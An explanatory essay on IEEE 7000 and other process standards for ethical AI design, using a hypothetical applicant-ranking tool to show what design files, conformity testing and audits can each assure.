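# Process Standards for Ethical AI Design and Conformity Testing: What Each Can Assure

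## Process standards, performance standards and assurance

Standards for ethical AI often prescribe how an organisation must design a system, including whom it consults, which values it considers and what it writes down. IEEE 7000, from the engineering association IEEE, does this but sets no level of performance that the finished system must reach. Buyers therefore have to decide whether a system still needs testing when the vendor supplies a complete file, with notes of talks with the people affected, a list of their values, the requirements that follow from each value, and management's signature.

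A hypothetical vendor has a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants so that recruiters can invite those at the top. The vendor followed IEEE 7000 from start to finish and listed fairness to applicants as a value in its documentation.

The buyer wants assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which sets the field's vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, for a certain time and under certain conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "The ranking tool is fair" does not meet this definition. A statement that comes closer is that, for warehouse jobs in one country over the next year, the tool shortlists qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than five percentage points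 apart (an illustrative figure), with 95% confidence.

The same standard counts the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits as evidence, and its definition does not make a design file inferior to the others. Whether the evidence supports a claim depends on the argument that connects them. An argument is valid only if the truth of all its premises guarantees the conclusion. The buyer's file supplies one premise, that the team followed the process. To reach a conclusion about shortlists, the buyer needs another premise, roughly that teams which follow this process build tools that treat men and women alike. The file cannot supply this second premise because it is an empirical claim about the process in general. How far a file can replace testing depends on how far the buyer can accept that claim.

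The level of confidence needed in a system depends on how it is used. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) ties the strength of the grounds for confidence to the degree of dependence on the system, and gives software as an example of a technology with a history of problems. A recruiter who reads only the twenty top-ranked applications depends almost entirely on the ranking, while one who reads every application depends on it little.

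### Three claims about one system

A good design file makes it easy to slide between three claims:

1. The team followed the process.
2. The system meets its own requirements.
3. The system is ethically acceptable.

A team can follow the process and still build a tool that fails its requirements, and a tool can meet its requirements and still be unacceptable. If a team consulted applicants, recorded fairness as a value and wrote a sensible requirement, but an engineer then trained the hiring tool on past decisions that favoured men, the tool may well fail that requirement. If the tool meets every requirement but ranks applicants who took years out to care for a relative last, because nobody considered them, many people would call it unacceptable. A vendor who has never heard of IEEE 7000 can also, with skill or luck, release a tool that harms nobody.

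Honest records can show that the team followed the process, but someone has to run or examine the tool to find out whether it meets its requirements. Acceptability is harder to establish because it depends on whether the requirements are the right ones and strict enough, which measuring the tool against those same requirements cannot show. The design file helps here because it records whom the team asked, which values came up and which of them the team set aside, information that a test report usually lacks. Process evidence is therefore more than a weak substitute for test evidence, since it also helps support a claim about acceptability that tests do not address.

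### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines the terms used in testing and certification. Conformity assessment means showing that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The object can be a product, process, design, person or organisation, so a buyer reading a certificate should first check which object it covers.

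| Activity | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | With the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure | A laboratory feeds 5,000 made-up applications (illustrative) to the tool and compares the scores of men and women |
| Inspection | Examining an object and deciding whether it conforms, by detailed requirements or, where these are general, by professional judgement | A specialist goes through the tool's screens to see whether recruiters can override a score |
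| Audit | Gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively, to find how far it fulfils the requirements | An auditor reads the design file and interviews the team |
| Certification | A third party's statement, after a review and a decision, that an object fulfils the requirements | A certification body issues a certificate for the vendor's design process |

Testing in this sense can end with just a number. It becomes conformity testing when someone compares that number with a requirement precise enough that a system could fail it. Audits are broader than the table suggests, since ISO/IEC also allows for audits of products, but an auditor of a design process works mainly from records, interviews and observed practice.

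The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. The first party is whoever provides the object, including a consultant who works for the vendor and under its control. The second party has a user's interest in the object. This category includes buyers, consumer groups and regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. The vendor's file is therefore first-party evidence, and if the vendor relies on it to state that the project conforms to IEEE 7000, that statement is a declaration rather than a certification, which only a third party can issue.

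Independent assessment addresses the worry that a vendor is marking its own work, but it does not change what is being assessed. An independent certificate for a design process covers only that process, and a buyer who takes it as a finding about the tool has misread it.

### Types of standard

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) separates standards that require procedures from standards that define results. A process standard is the first kind and lists the activities an organisation must carry out and record. IEEE 7000 is the most relevant AI example here, although it also applies to other products and services.

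A management system standard is a process standard for a whole organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. It covers how a company runs its AI work in general, so it is less directly tied to the product than IEEE 7000, which follows a particular system through its design. A company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without any outsider having looked closely at a given system, such as its ranking tool.

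A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach, usually with a way to measure it. Clear examples are scarce in AI ethics. Schiff's closest examples are two technical reports, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on robustness testing and ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias assessment, and Schiff adds that such documents often do not set precise numerical thresholds. They help a laboratory measure bias in the ranking tool, but they may not specify how much bias is acceptable.

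A buyer who distrusts the file and decides to test the tool still needs a limit to test against. If no standard supplies one, it has to come from the law, the contract or the vendor's own requirements. If it comes from the vendor, the test depends on the design process it was meant to check. Schiff notes that in practice many standards mix the two approaches, setting procedures for the organisation and measurable performance requirements where feasible.

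### Why regulators write process rules

The standard explanation for why rules target anything other than results comes from work on regulation in general. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage they target. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules prescribe results, and management-based rules require the firm to plan by identifying hazards, choosing its own countermeasures, monitoring them and correcting what goes wrong. A process standard for ethical design belongs with the management-based rules.

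Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output, or a good proxy for it, and on how alike the firms are, both at a given moment and over time. A performance rule is workable where measurement is cheap. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find out what works and prescribe it. Where measurement is expensive and firms differ, neither approach is suitable. They see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules in that situation, other things being equal, because such rules draw on firms' knowledge of their own operations, which is better than any inspector's.

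Process standards seem to suit ethical AI because dignity and autonomy are hard to measure, AI products have little in common, and the technology changes quickly. These are reasons for a government to choose a process standard when measuring results is expensive, but they do not show that following a plan produces the intended result. The case for process standards also weakens wherever some part of the output is cheap to measure. With the ranking tool, shortlist rates for men and women are fairly cheap to measure if the data record sex, but it is harder to measure whether applicants feel that the tool treated them with respect. The case for a process standard can therefore be stronger for one value than for another within the same product.

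Coglianese and Lazer also model when a firm will plan honestly, treating planning and carrying out the plan as separate decisions. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without regulation, a firm plans if the expected value *E(M)* exceeds *C*, and it carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. A regulator can add a penalty *P1* for not planning and a penalty *P2* for planning without following through. With *P2* in place, the firm carries out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P2*, that is, if any loss from doing so is smaller than the penalty.

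Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough, because they discover that the measures pay for themselves. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this, requiring firms to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, but the results were self-reported and "at least some" could mean only a few. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the harder one, where firms would neither plan nor follow through without outside pressure. The ranking tool is probably such a case, because repairs cost the vendor money, while the harm falls on rejected applicants who may never learn how the tool scored them.

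Enforcement can discourage firms from looking for problems, which they illustrate with numbers. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. Then *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Suppose the regulator also forces firms to act on whatever they find, and there is a 10% chance of finding something that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million. *E(M)* falls to a loss of $100,000 ($100,000 minus $200,000), so the firm would rather not look. A vendor that must repair every harm it records has the same reason to record few. IEEE 7000 is voluntary, so it carries no penalties unless a law, a contract or a customer imposes them. The same authors warn that some firms will adopt the guidelines of voluntary programmes as a public relations ploy.

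### Box-ticking and gaming

The usual complaint about process standards is that they encourage box-ticking, and Schiff warns that poorly designed ones can lead to rigid and superficial compliance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute part of the problem to vague wording. If a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector can be sure what would violate it, and an inspector who has grown close to the firm can interpret the ambiguity in its favour. A regulator can give more detailed instructions, but these remove the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a process rule. Inspectors also need the expertise to judge a firm's procedures. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat companies to plan their own hygiene controls, and a 2002 government review found that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate those plans. Auditors of ethical design face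 a comparable task, but the science behind it is less settled.

Performance standards are vulnerable to gaming. Suppose a standard caps the gap between the shares of men and women on the tool's shortlist. The vendor can meet it by adding women at the bottom of the list, where recruiters rarely look. The measured gap closes, but the same people get interviews as before. Schiff adds that such standards can be hard to audit and can leave organisations unsure how to comply. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a uniform limit may also be too strict for some firms and too lax for others.

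Neither complaint is decisive, partly because regulators can use process and performance standards together. The same Department of Agriculture sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside its planning rules. Testing could not be enough on its own, because samples are few and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

### Where IEEE 7000 came from

The IEEE 7000 project was approved on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021). Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the working group and head of an institute for information systems and society in Vienna, describes its development in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022). Spiekermann, whose textbook on ethical design was the starting point, wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. The 2018 draft was tested in case studies, and the group then spent two years revising it and answering over a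 thousand comments. In all, 154 experts took part at some point, and 93% of the ballot favoured publication.

The group wanted the standard to provide a method for any system, one that starts from the values of the people affected. It agreed early on that the standard should not focus mainly on "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission. In its launch statement, IEEE (2021) quotes Spiekermann as placing this method, value-based engineering, "at the heart" of the standard.

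IEEE approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021 and published it on 15 September. In November 2022 it also became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, through a fast-track procedure. The foreword to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) names the joint ISO and IEC committee that adopted it. The general notices that IEEE attaches to its standards state that following a standard does not amount to complying with the law. A more important limit appears in the scope statement of IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), which states that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. The team behind the ranking tool must therefore decide for itself what a fair score is, using the steps that IEEE 7000 prescribes.

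## How IEEE 7000 turns values into documented requirements

The steps fall into five processes, described in clauses 7 to 11 of the standard. The team first describes the system and the setting in which people will use it. It then collects and ranks values, writes requirements that serve those values, and designs the system to counter threats to those requirements. In the fifth process, transparency management, the team keeps a record throughout the other four. For each process, the standard gives a purpose, outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs.

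IEEE 7000 aims to produce a product plan that combines ethical and functional requirements. In *Technology and Society*, Spiekermann calls the obstacle the "two-domain problem", which is that companies run innovation management and engineering as separate processes that need to be connected.

### The people involved

Much of that bridging falls to the Value Lead, a role that IEEE 7000 introduces. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) expect this person to know moral philosophy, understand widely accepted principles such as privacy in conceptual and technical detail, and have a good grasp of system development. Quoting the standard, they add that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers, product managers and developers all share the work. Both helped write the standard, so their account is well informed but hardly detached.

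The online guide *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)* names seven further roles: Top Management Champion, Senior Product Manager, System Expert, Risk Lead, User Advocate, Moderator and Transparency Manager. The guide also maps these onto Scrum, a common way of organising software teams. It makes the product owner Senior Product Manager, Risk Lead and User Advocate at once, and a note beside the entry raises a possible conflict of goals. That risk is probably real, because at a small vendor the person who wants the ranking tool on sale by spring could also be the one who speaks for the applicants.

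### Describing the system and its setting

The first process begins with a product idea and a concept of operations, a broad outline, in words or diagrams, of what the organisation intends the system to do. The outline covers how the system should work from the users' perspective and in what context, according to Winkler's doctoral thesis, *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023), which Spiekermann supervised. The team identifies stakeholders and studies feasibility, for which the standard has an annex on legal, social and environmental questions. The team also examines how much control it has over parts of the system that other companies run.

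*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) set out the method a year before IEEE approved the standard. It separates direct stakeholders, who use or buy a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never interact with it but are affected by it. Recruiters are direct stakeholders of the ranking tool. Applicants are indirect stakeholders because they apply to an employer and may never learn that the tool exists. A team that consulted only the tool's users would leave out everyone the tool rejects.

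A different difficulty arises if the vendor rents the language model inside its tool from another company. The 2020 paper recommends checking whether the vendor can get access to such outside components, since a supplier's failings will affect the applicants whatever the vendor does. When Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method on a telemedicine start-up that connects patients with doctors by video, the start-up had to look for an unusually open cloud provider for this reason.

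The process produces a refined concept of operations and a record of the team's findings on context, stakeholders and feasibility. All later work depends on these documents, which are partly guesswork. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that a team can foresee a system's real uses only to a limited degree, and they recommend describing the context again after launch.

### Asking people what matters

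Once they have the concept of operations, the project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives look for the values at stake by working through three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. The questions below follow the wording of Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), and the answers for the ranking tool are invented.

- **Utilitarianism:** Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale? An applicant whom one employer's tool ranks low loses one job. If most large employers bought the same tool, that applicant might not get an interview anywhere.
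- **Virtue ethics:** What would wide use do, over the long term, to the character of the people it affects? Recruiters might lose the habit of reading an application with care, and applicants might learn to write for the software.
- **Duty ethics:** Which personal maxims does the system touch that team members consider so important that they want society to preserve them? Someone might hold that nobody should be turned away from a job without a reason.

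All three theories come from the Western tradition. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. Winkler also cautions that nobody has shown that one short question captures a whole ethical theory, and that some affected people, such as young children or people who cannot read, may be unable to answer and will need someone to represent them. Winkler thinks people need training before they apply the duty question, because they can mistake the ideology of the day for a universal law.

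The Value Lead is supposed to keep ready-made lists of principles out of these discussions because they influence the answers. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group had not read the list and went to the shop to talk to customers, where they identified helpfulness, meaning quick service on the spot.

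Analysts have to turn the untidy things people say in these conversations into named values. In the telemedicine case, one participant worried that patients might lie on video to get a sick note and complained of a lack of accountability. The analyst recorded accountability, which the participant had named, and honesty, which the participant had only implied. The analysts sorted 467 such points into 14 clusters over several days.

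Each cluster centres on a core value, which IEEE defines as a value identified as central for the system in its context. The other members of the cluster are value qualities, called "value demonstrators" in the standard, which are the ways the core value can be shown or harmed. For privacy, a value quality might be informed consent or data security. In the 2020 paper, the analysts found the core values by counting how often each value came up. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that counting can obscure an essential value that few people mention, so they advise the Value Lead to rely on personal judgement and then confirm the result with stakeholders. Two competent Value Leads could therefore draw up different clusters from the same interviews.

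Stakeholders also leave gaps when they describe their values. For example, few people who worry about their privacy will think of the right to move their data to another provider. The Value Lead fills these gaps by drawing on law and philosophy, a step called conceptual analysis.

### Ranking the values

Management now has to decide which clusters matter most. Spiekermann and Winkler reproduce seven criteria from the standard for this:

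1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own personal maxims.
4. It respects its own stated ethical principles, if it has any.
5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
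7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

The list is a weak tool for ranking values. Winkler says that the first criterion concerns the whole system, so it is unclear how it would help rank one value above another, and that people disagree about what is good for society. The seventh is hard to apply because there are so many guidelines. Most of the criteria work better as conditions that a decent project should meet.

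When values are harder to rank, the standard uses five principles from the philosopher Max Scheler, who thought values have a natural order. A value ranks higher if it lasts longer, is less divisible, depends less on other values, gives deeper satisfaction, and depends less on any particular thing or person that carries it. Winkler reproduces the standard's examples, in which fairness ranks above convenience. The principles would help the vendor if recruiters wanted a faster tool at the applicants' expense, but they would help much less with a choice between fairness and dignity, which both seem to rank high on all five.

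Spiekermann and Winkler say that value-based engineering does not treat core values as trade-offs. But the ranking of those values determines development priorities, so if money runs short, developers will presumably do less to support the lowest-ranked values.

Top management ranks the values, and stakeholders cannot veto the ranking. In the telemedicine case, the researchers advised putting knowledge first and building a platform on which doctors support each other. The chief executive chose to put equality first, meaning equal access to good specialists whatever a patient's insurance. The 2020 paper recommends that executives not push a ranking through against stakeholders, and that they endorse their decision openly and by name. It also says that dropping the product must be an option.

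The team then checks the ranking against the law and international guidelines. If customers of the fashion shop ranked helpfulness above privacy, the team would raise privacy at least far enough for the system to comply with the law. The process ends with a list of value priorities.

### From a value to a requirement

In the third process, ethical requirements definition, the project team translates each pair of core value and value quality into one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs), because a ranked list of values doesn't tell engineers what to build. An EVR can be technical or organisational. None of the five EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler give for equality in the telemedicine case is technical. A database of specialists does little for poor patients unless the specialists agree to treat them at an affordable price, which the company has to arrange with them.

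The team derives system requirements from the EVRs that are specific enough for developers to work from. According to Winkler, the team also identifies a qualitative or quantitative quality metric for each one.

The chain runs from core value to value quality to EVR, and then to threats and controls. A threat is anything that could prevent the system or the organisation from fulfilling the EVR. A control counters the threat, and can be a system requirement or an organisational policy or procedure. The team numbers each link and enters it in the Value Register, so that a reader can trace a feature of the finished design back to the value it serves.

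According to the theory behind the chain, engineers cannot build fairness or dignity into software directly. They can build what the standard calls value dispositions, which are characteristics of a system that enable or inhibit a value. In the telemedicine case, hiding a patient's insurance status from the doctor would be a disposition that supports equality. Whether patients then receive equal care also depends on the doctors, which matters to anyone who later wants to measure the result.

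### Threats, controls and the design paths

The fourth process, ethical risk-based design, takes in the EVRs and the system requirements and produces a set of controls and a design that includes them. Spiekermann and Winkler describe three paths an EVR can take from here.

Some EVRs need only a decision by management. For example, the button for summoning staff in the fashion shop's app is useless unless the shop employs enough staff.

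Most technical EVRs take the ordinary path. The development team lists the threats that could keep the EVR from being fulfilled and finds a control for each. In the 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend a light version that fits into a company's usual cycle of prototypes and trials. They value it partly because it gets developers used to thinking about what might go wrong.

The high-risk path is for EVRs of great ethical or legal importance. The 2020 paper requires it where a failure would breach legally recognised values or would be likely to harm people's life or health. The team first sets a level of protection for each EVR by asking how stakeholders would be affected if the system did not meet it. It then assesses how likely each threat is, chooses controls that match the possible damage, and documents the risk that remains. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that threats to many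 human values are hard to quantify and think it enough to judge whether a threat is realistic, so a team can complete this path without calculating probabilities.

Winkler doubts that this process can repair mistakes written into the requirements during earlier steps. Aerospace companies design software by similar methods, yet two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed. Winkler traces the trouble to contradictory business goals. Airlines wanted fuel efficiency, which called for larger engines that changed how the aircraft flew, but they also wanted minimal new pilot training. The risk assessment came after these goals and accommodated them. Something similar could happen with the ranking tool. If its concept of operations assumes that recruiters read only the top twenty applications, the fourth process may improve the selection of those twenty, but by then it is late to ask whether someone should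 read the rest.

### Keeping the record

Transparency management turns the results of the other four processes into a record for people outside the team. The intended readers include users, auditors, possible certifiers and government agencies. IEEE adapted this process from the information management process in two general engineering standards, with more emphasis on open communication with stakeholders.

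The main document is the Value Register. According to the 2020 paper, it should contain the value clusters, the priorities, the names of the participating stakeholders, and a record of who signed off on the project. It should also show where the stakeholders agreed or disagreed about particular value qualities and EVRs. The disagreements may be the most useful part for an outsider, because complete agreement among many stakeholders would be somewhat suspicious.

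The vendor of the ranking tool might have the following two rows in its register. All the entries are illustrative.

| Entry | Row 1.1.1 | Row 2.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness | Dignity |
| Value quality | Equal access to interviews | Respect for people who are turned down |
| EVR | Every group's selection rate is at least 0.8 of the highest group's rate | Rejected applicants get a reason they can understand |
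| Design path | High-risk | Ordinary |
| Threat | The tool learns from past hiring decisions that favoured men | The tool produces only a score, and recruiters have no time to explain it |
| Control | Engineers take past hiring decisions out of the training data and hold back any version whose rates fall short | The tool drafts a reason in plain words, and a recruiter corrects it before sending |
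| Validation result | Lowest ratio in a trial: 0.84 | Three applicant representatives read ten letters and found them clear |

The team put the fairness row on the high-risk path because discrimination in hiring is a legal matter. They left dignity on the ordinary path, which would be a mistake in a country where applicants have a legal right to an explanation.

The first EVR means that if the tool selects 30% of the men, it must select at least 24% of the women. A system can fail this, so it works as a requirement for conformity testing. But the register has to state whether "selected" means the top twenty or everyone above a certain score, which groups the team compares, and over what period. Without these entries, two honest people could calculate different ratios for the same tool.

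The second EVR has no number but is still respectable. It closely resembles a model example from Spiekermann and Winkler, in which users must be able to give informed consent on the basis of information "comprehensible for laypeople". The problem is later in the row. The vendor chose the three representatives and the ten letters, and the EVR doesn't specify how many unclear letters would have counted as a failure. A stricter test might have required that nine out of ten rejected applicants in a trial can explain the reason in their own words. That would not capture all of dignity, but it would be a test the letters could fail.

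### Whether a number is compulsory

Spiekermann and Winkler want vendors to do this. They write that EVRs in the register can "even give concrete, quantified and testable thresholds", which the organisation can later use for testing and certification. They say the organisation also records in the register whether validation confirmed that the system creates the intended values or prevents harm to them. If a value does not appear as planned, or an unexpected one appears, the team records this too and can start another round of analysis.

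A buyer needs to know which parts of IEEE 7000 a vendor must follow to conform. Under IEEE's rules of wording, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. This distinction is easily lost in a summary. Spiekermann and Winkler, for example, say that five organisational conditions "must" be met, including sufficient time and resources for defining ethical requirements. These conditions come from the introduction, which is formally not part of the standard. It says only that the standard is easier to apply where an organisation has such policies, so a vendor that gave its team too little time would not breach that passage.

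The evidence suggests that IEEE 7000 at most recommends setting thresholds. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler divide their method into 14 requirements and 20 recommendations. Deriving EVRs is a requirement, while setting minimum thresholds for them is a recommendation. The paper predates the final text of the standard, so it can't establish what the standard requires, but later accounts are consistent with it. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2022 that a team can qualify an EVR with adjectives such as "easy" or give it a number. According to Winkler's summary, the standard allows both qualitative and quantitative metrics. IEEE's own overview of the processes, in clause 1, does not require a numerical threshold. On this evidence, the dignity row conforms as well as the fairness row does, and the vendor could have written "applicants of all groups have a fair chance" instead of the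 0.8 threshold.

Spiekermann and Winkler argue for thresholds because, without an agreed minimum, some organisations will do as little as they can. They point to European companies that "inform" customers about data collection in long legal texts that laypeople can hardly understand, or cover half the screen with a consent form until the user gives in. Such companies can claim to have asked for consent.

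IEEE's overview includes validation in the process, but it is less clear whether the standard requires it. The overview states that as the team builds EVRs into the design, "the value dispositions are validated for incorporation of the specified values". Under IEEE's rules, this sentence describes the process but does not impose a duty, which would take a "shall" in the detailed clauses. A buyer who wants to rely on validation would need to check clauses 9 and 10 for that word. IEEE (2021) offers the standard through its free-access programme.

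The overview also doesn't specify how a team validates. A team could check whether a design incorporates a value by running a prototype on thousands of applications or by reviewing the drawings in a meeting. For the dignity row, checking that the design includes a plain-language letter would arguably be enough, even if nobody has received one yet. Only running the prototype produces test evidence, so a buyer who sees "validated" in the register still has to ask what the team did.

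Measurement can also happen after launch. The 2020 paper requires stakeholder feedback on the value priorities once the system is in use and recommends monitoring whether the controls work. For the ranking tool, this could mean recalculating the selection rates every quarter for real applicants.

### Where the standard stops

The five processes cover two stages of a product's life, concept exploration and development, and end with the design. Winkler notes that the standard does not cover the implementation of that design. A project could therefore follow all five processes and still contain a programmer's error that reverses the order of the ranking. IEEE says the standard can also help with ongoing supervision, but it places the processes themselves in the early stages.

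IEEE considers the standard most applicable to systems with a known context or typical uses, such as a care robot for a nursing home, and less usable for generic products such as a computer chip. A tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in one country is a good candidate. If the vendor sells the same tool to any employer for any job, its team can no longer identify the stakeholders with much confidence. The standard does not cover health, safety and security in detail, because other standards deal with them.

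IEEE also states that using the standard "cannot guarantee" an ethical system. The result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply the standard, and on whether the organisation carries out what they recommend. The processes do not prescribe what is ethical or unethical.

IEEE 7000's lack of specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy has practical effects even on a well-organized register like the one above. The vendor's EVR set a minimum ratio of 0.8 between shortlisting rates, while the buyer in the earlier example wanted the rates no more than five percentage points apart. For simplicity, suppose that all applicants are qualified. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, it meets the EVR exactly but exceeds the buyer's limit by one percentage point. If it selects 3% of men and 2% of women, it meets the buyer's limit but fails the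 EVR, because the ratio is 0.67. IEEE 7000 does not require either side to prefer one measure over the other.

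## What an audit of the design record establishes

An auditor who opens the ranking tool's file checks whether the team did what IEEE 7000 requires and has the records to prove it. The auditor does not have to decide whether the vendor's ratio or the buyer's percentage-point limit is the fairer measure. The glossary in the standard's ISO/IEC/IEEE edition defines an audit as an independent examination of work products to assess compliance with "specifications, standards, contractual agreements, or other criteria". This definition includes contracts, so if the purchase contract contains the five-point limit, the auditor can check the vendor's records against that limit as well as against IEEE 7000.

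### What the auditor checks

The conformance clause of IEEE 7000, clause 4, takes up a page at most, so most of the checklist has to come from later clauses. The auditor searches these for the word "shall", and a team that skips anything marked this way has departed from the standard, however good the rest of its file is. Notes contain no requirements, and all ten annexes are informative, including the one on control over AI systems. The auditor therefore can't fault the vendor for ignoring that annex, although it seems the most relevant one for a tool like this.

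The Art of Service's *IEEE 7000*, a compliance vendor's paraphrased summary, gives a rough idea of the checklist's length. It lists 28 activities under clauses 7 to 11, plus the expected outcomes of each process and two items on roles and team competence. It does not mark which activities contain a "shall". But it includes validating EVRs with stakeholders under clause 9 and verifying and validating the design under clause 10, which makes it more likely that a vendor has to do some validation to conform, though not that it has to run the tool.

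The table takes one activity from each process. The records and questions are illustrative.

| Activity | Record the auditor asks for | Interview question |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people the system may affect (clause 7) | List of stakeholder groups, with reasons | To the product manager: which groups did you consider and leave out? |
| Obtain approval for the ranked values (clause 8) | Dated ranking with a signature | To the executive who signed: why is fairness above speed? |
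| Validate the EVRs with stakeholders (clause 9) | Minutes of the meeting | To an applicants' representative: did anyone explain the 0.8 threshold to you? |
| Verify and validate the design (clause 10) | Trial report behind the 0.84 in the register | To an engineer: which version did you run? |
| Share information about the system's ethical content (clause 11) | Documents sent to customers | To a recruiter: where would you look this up? |

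The interviews matter because one person can write an entire file. If the applicants' representative has never heard of the threshold, the auditor has reason to question the minutes.

The auditor can also follow the numbered chains in the Value Register in either direction. They can trace the finished tool's feature for drafting rejection letters back to dignity, or pick a complaint from the interview notes and look for the requirement that came out of it. Spiekermann and Winkler add that developers can continue the chain into the product roadmap. An auditor could then see whether the vendor postponed a fairness control twice to make room for an export button.

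If the audit finds no problems, the auditor can report that, as far as the sampled records and interviews show, the team carried out the required activities for version 3 of the ranking tool between March and November. The auditor can also report that the vendor set a minimum ratio of 0.8 and recorded 0.84 in a trial, but can't confirm the ratio that the tool achieves in use. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard also gives the auditor little basis for calling the vendor's values wrong, because it leaves the choice of values to project teams, stakeholder groups and the organisation's leaders.

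### The Joint Research Centre's review

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, examined how far IEEE's standards could support EU law. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed five IEEE standards, some still in draft, and three sets of certification criteria against the AI Act as the Commission had proposed it in April 2021.

Two experts assessed each document independently, using the same questionnaire, and then met to agree on a joint assessment. Its questions were about general matters, such as how hard it would be to demonstrate or test compliance, and about how well the document covered each relevant article of the proposal. A different group of experts then compared the most relevant documents with ISO and IEC work on the same subjects.

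The coverage score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates breadth multiplied by depth. A standard that deals with three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would score 0.56. A standard that deals with the whole article at a little over half the ideal depth would get the same score, so a reader can't tell from the number which case the experts meant.

IEEE 7000 scored 0.56 for risk management. The reviewers credited it with consulting stakeholders, considering the system's intended purpose and dealing with risks systematically, but found that it lacked a repeated process covering the system's whole life, including monitoring after it reaches the market. For transparency and information to users, it scored 0.33, higher than the 0.22 for IEEE's own draft standard on transparency. That draft dealt mostly with explaining a system's behaviour and only partly covered what the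 proposal required in the instructions for use.

IEEE 7000 scored 0.25 for data governance, against 0.60 for IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias. Even 0.25 may be too high for the purposes of an audit, because the reviewers based it largely on informative sections that treat data quality as a possible control. A vendor can conform without following those sections, so an auditor who finds conformity has learned little about the data used to train the tool.

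Soler Garrido and colleagues call the scores only indicative. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differs from the proposal, so the scores do not measure how well IEEE 7000 covers the law now in force.

Their findings on compliance have held up better. They judged that an organisation can demonstrate compliance with IEEE 7000, and others can verify it, fairly easily because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail. They also praised it as more prescriptive and closer to the product than the other international standards they had reviewed. But they found no guarantee that the values an organisation chooses will match the risks that the law addresses. The standard requires organisations to prioritise legal requirements, but assessing their ethical criteria is outside its scope, so someone would have to examine those criteria separately.

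The reviewers suggested building the law's specific risks into the standard and giving them priority in conformity checks. Besides confirming that the vendor had listed and ranked values, the ranking tool's auditor would then also check whether the list included discrimination in hiring and whether the vendor had dealt with it adequately.

### What an audit can find without a test

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can write a test for it. If nobody at the vendor thinks of applicants who took years out to care for a relative, the test suite has no case for them and the tool passes. An auditor who reads the interview notes might find that two people raised career breaks but the register has no row for them. The auditor needs to read patiently but doesn't need statistics, and can do this before the vendor has built anything to test.

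An auditor could use figures from Spiekermann and Winkler as a rough benchmark. In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who analysed the telemedicine start-up's platform identified 54 different ways it could violate values and 63 values it could promote. If, hypothetically, the vendor of the ranking tool consulted twenty people and recorded six values, it either asked them very little or discarded much of what they said. They also claim that value-based engineering detects ten times more harms than ordinary development. That figure comes from a working paper Spiekermann co-wrote, and detecting a harm does not prevent it, but even a much smaller advantage would give an auditor plenty to follow up.

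Audits can also expose decisions that nobody took responsibility for. The tool might show recruiters only the top twenty applications because a designer drew a screen with room for twenty. A tester would accept this limit and measure who gets into the twenty, while an auditor would ask who approved it and report if no one could say.

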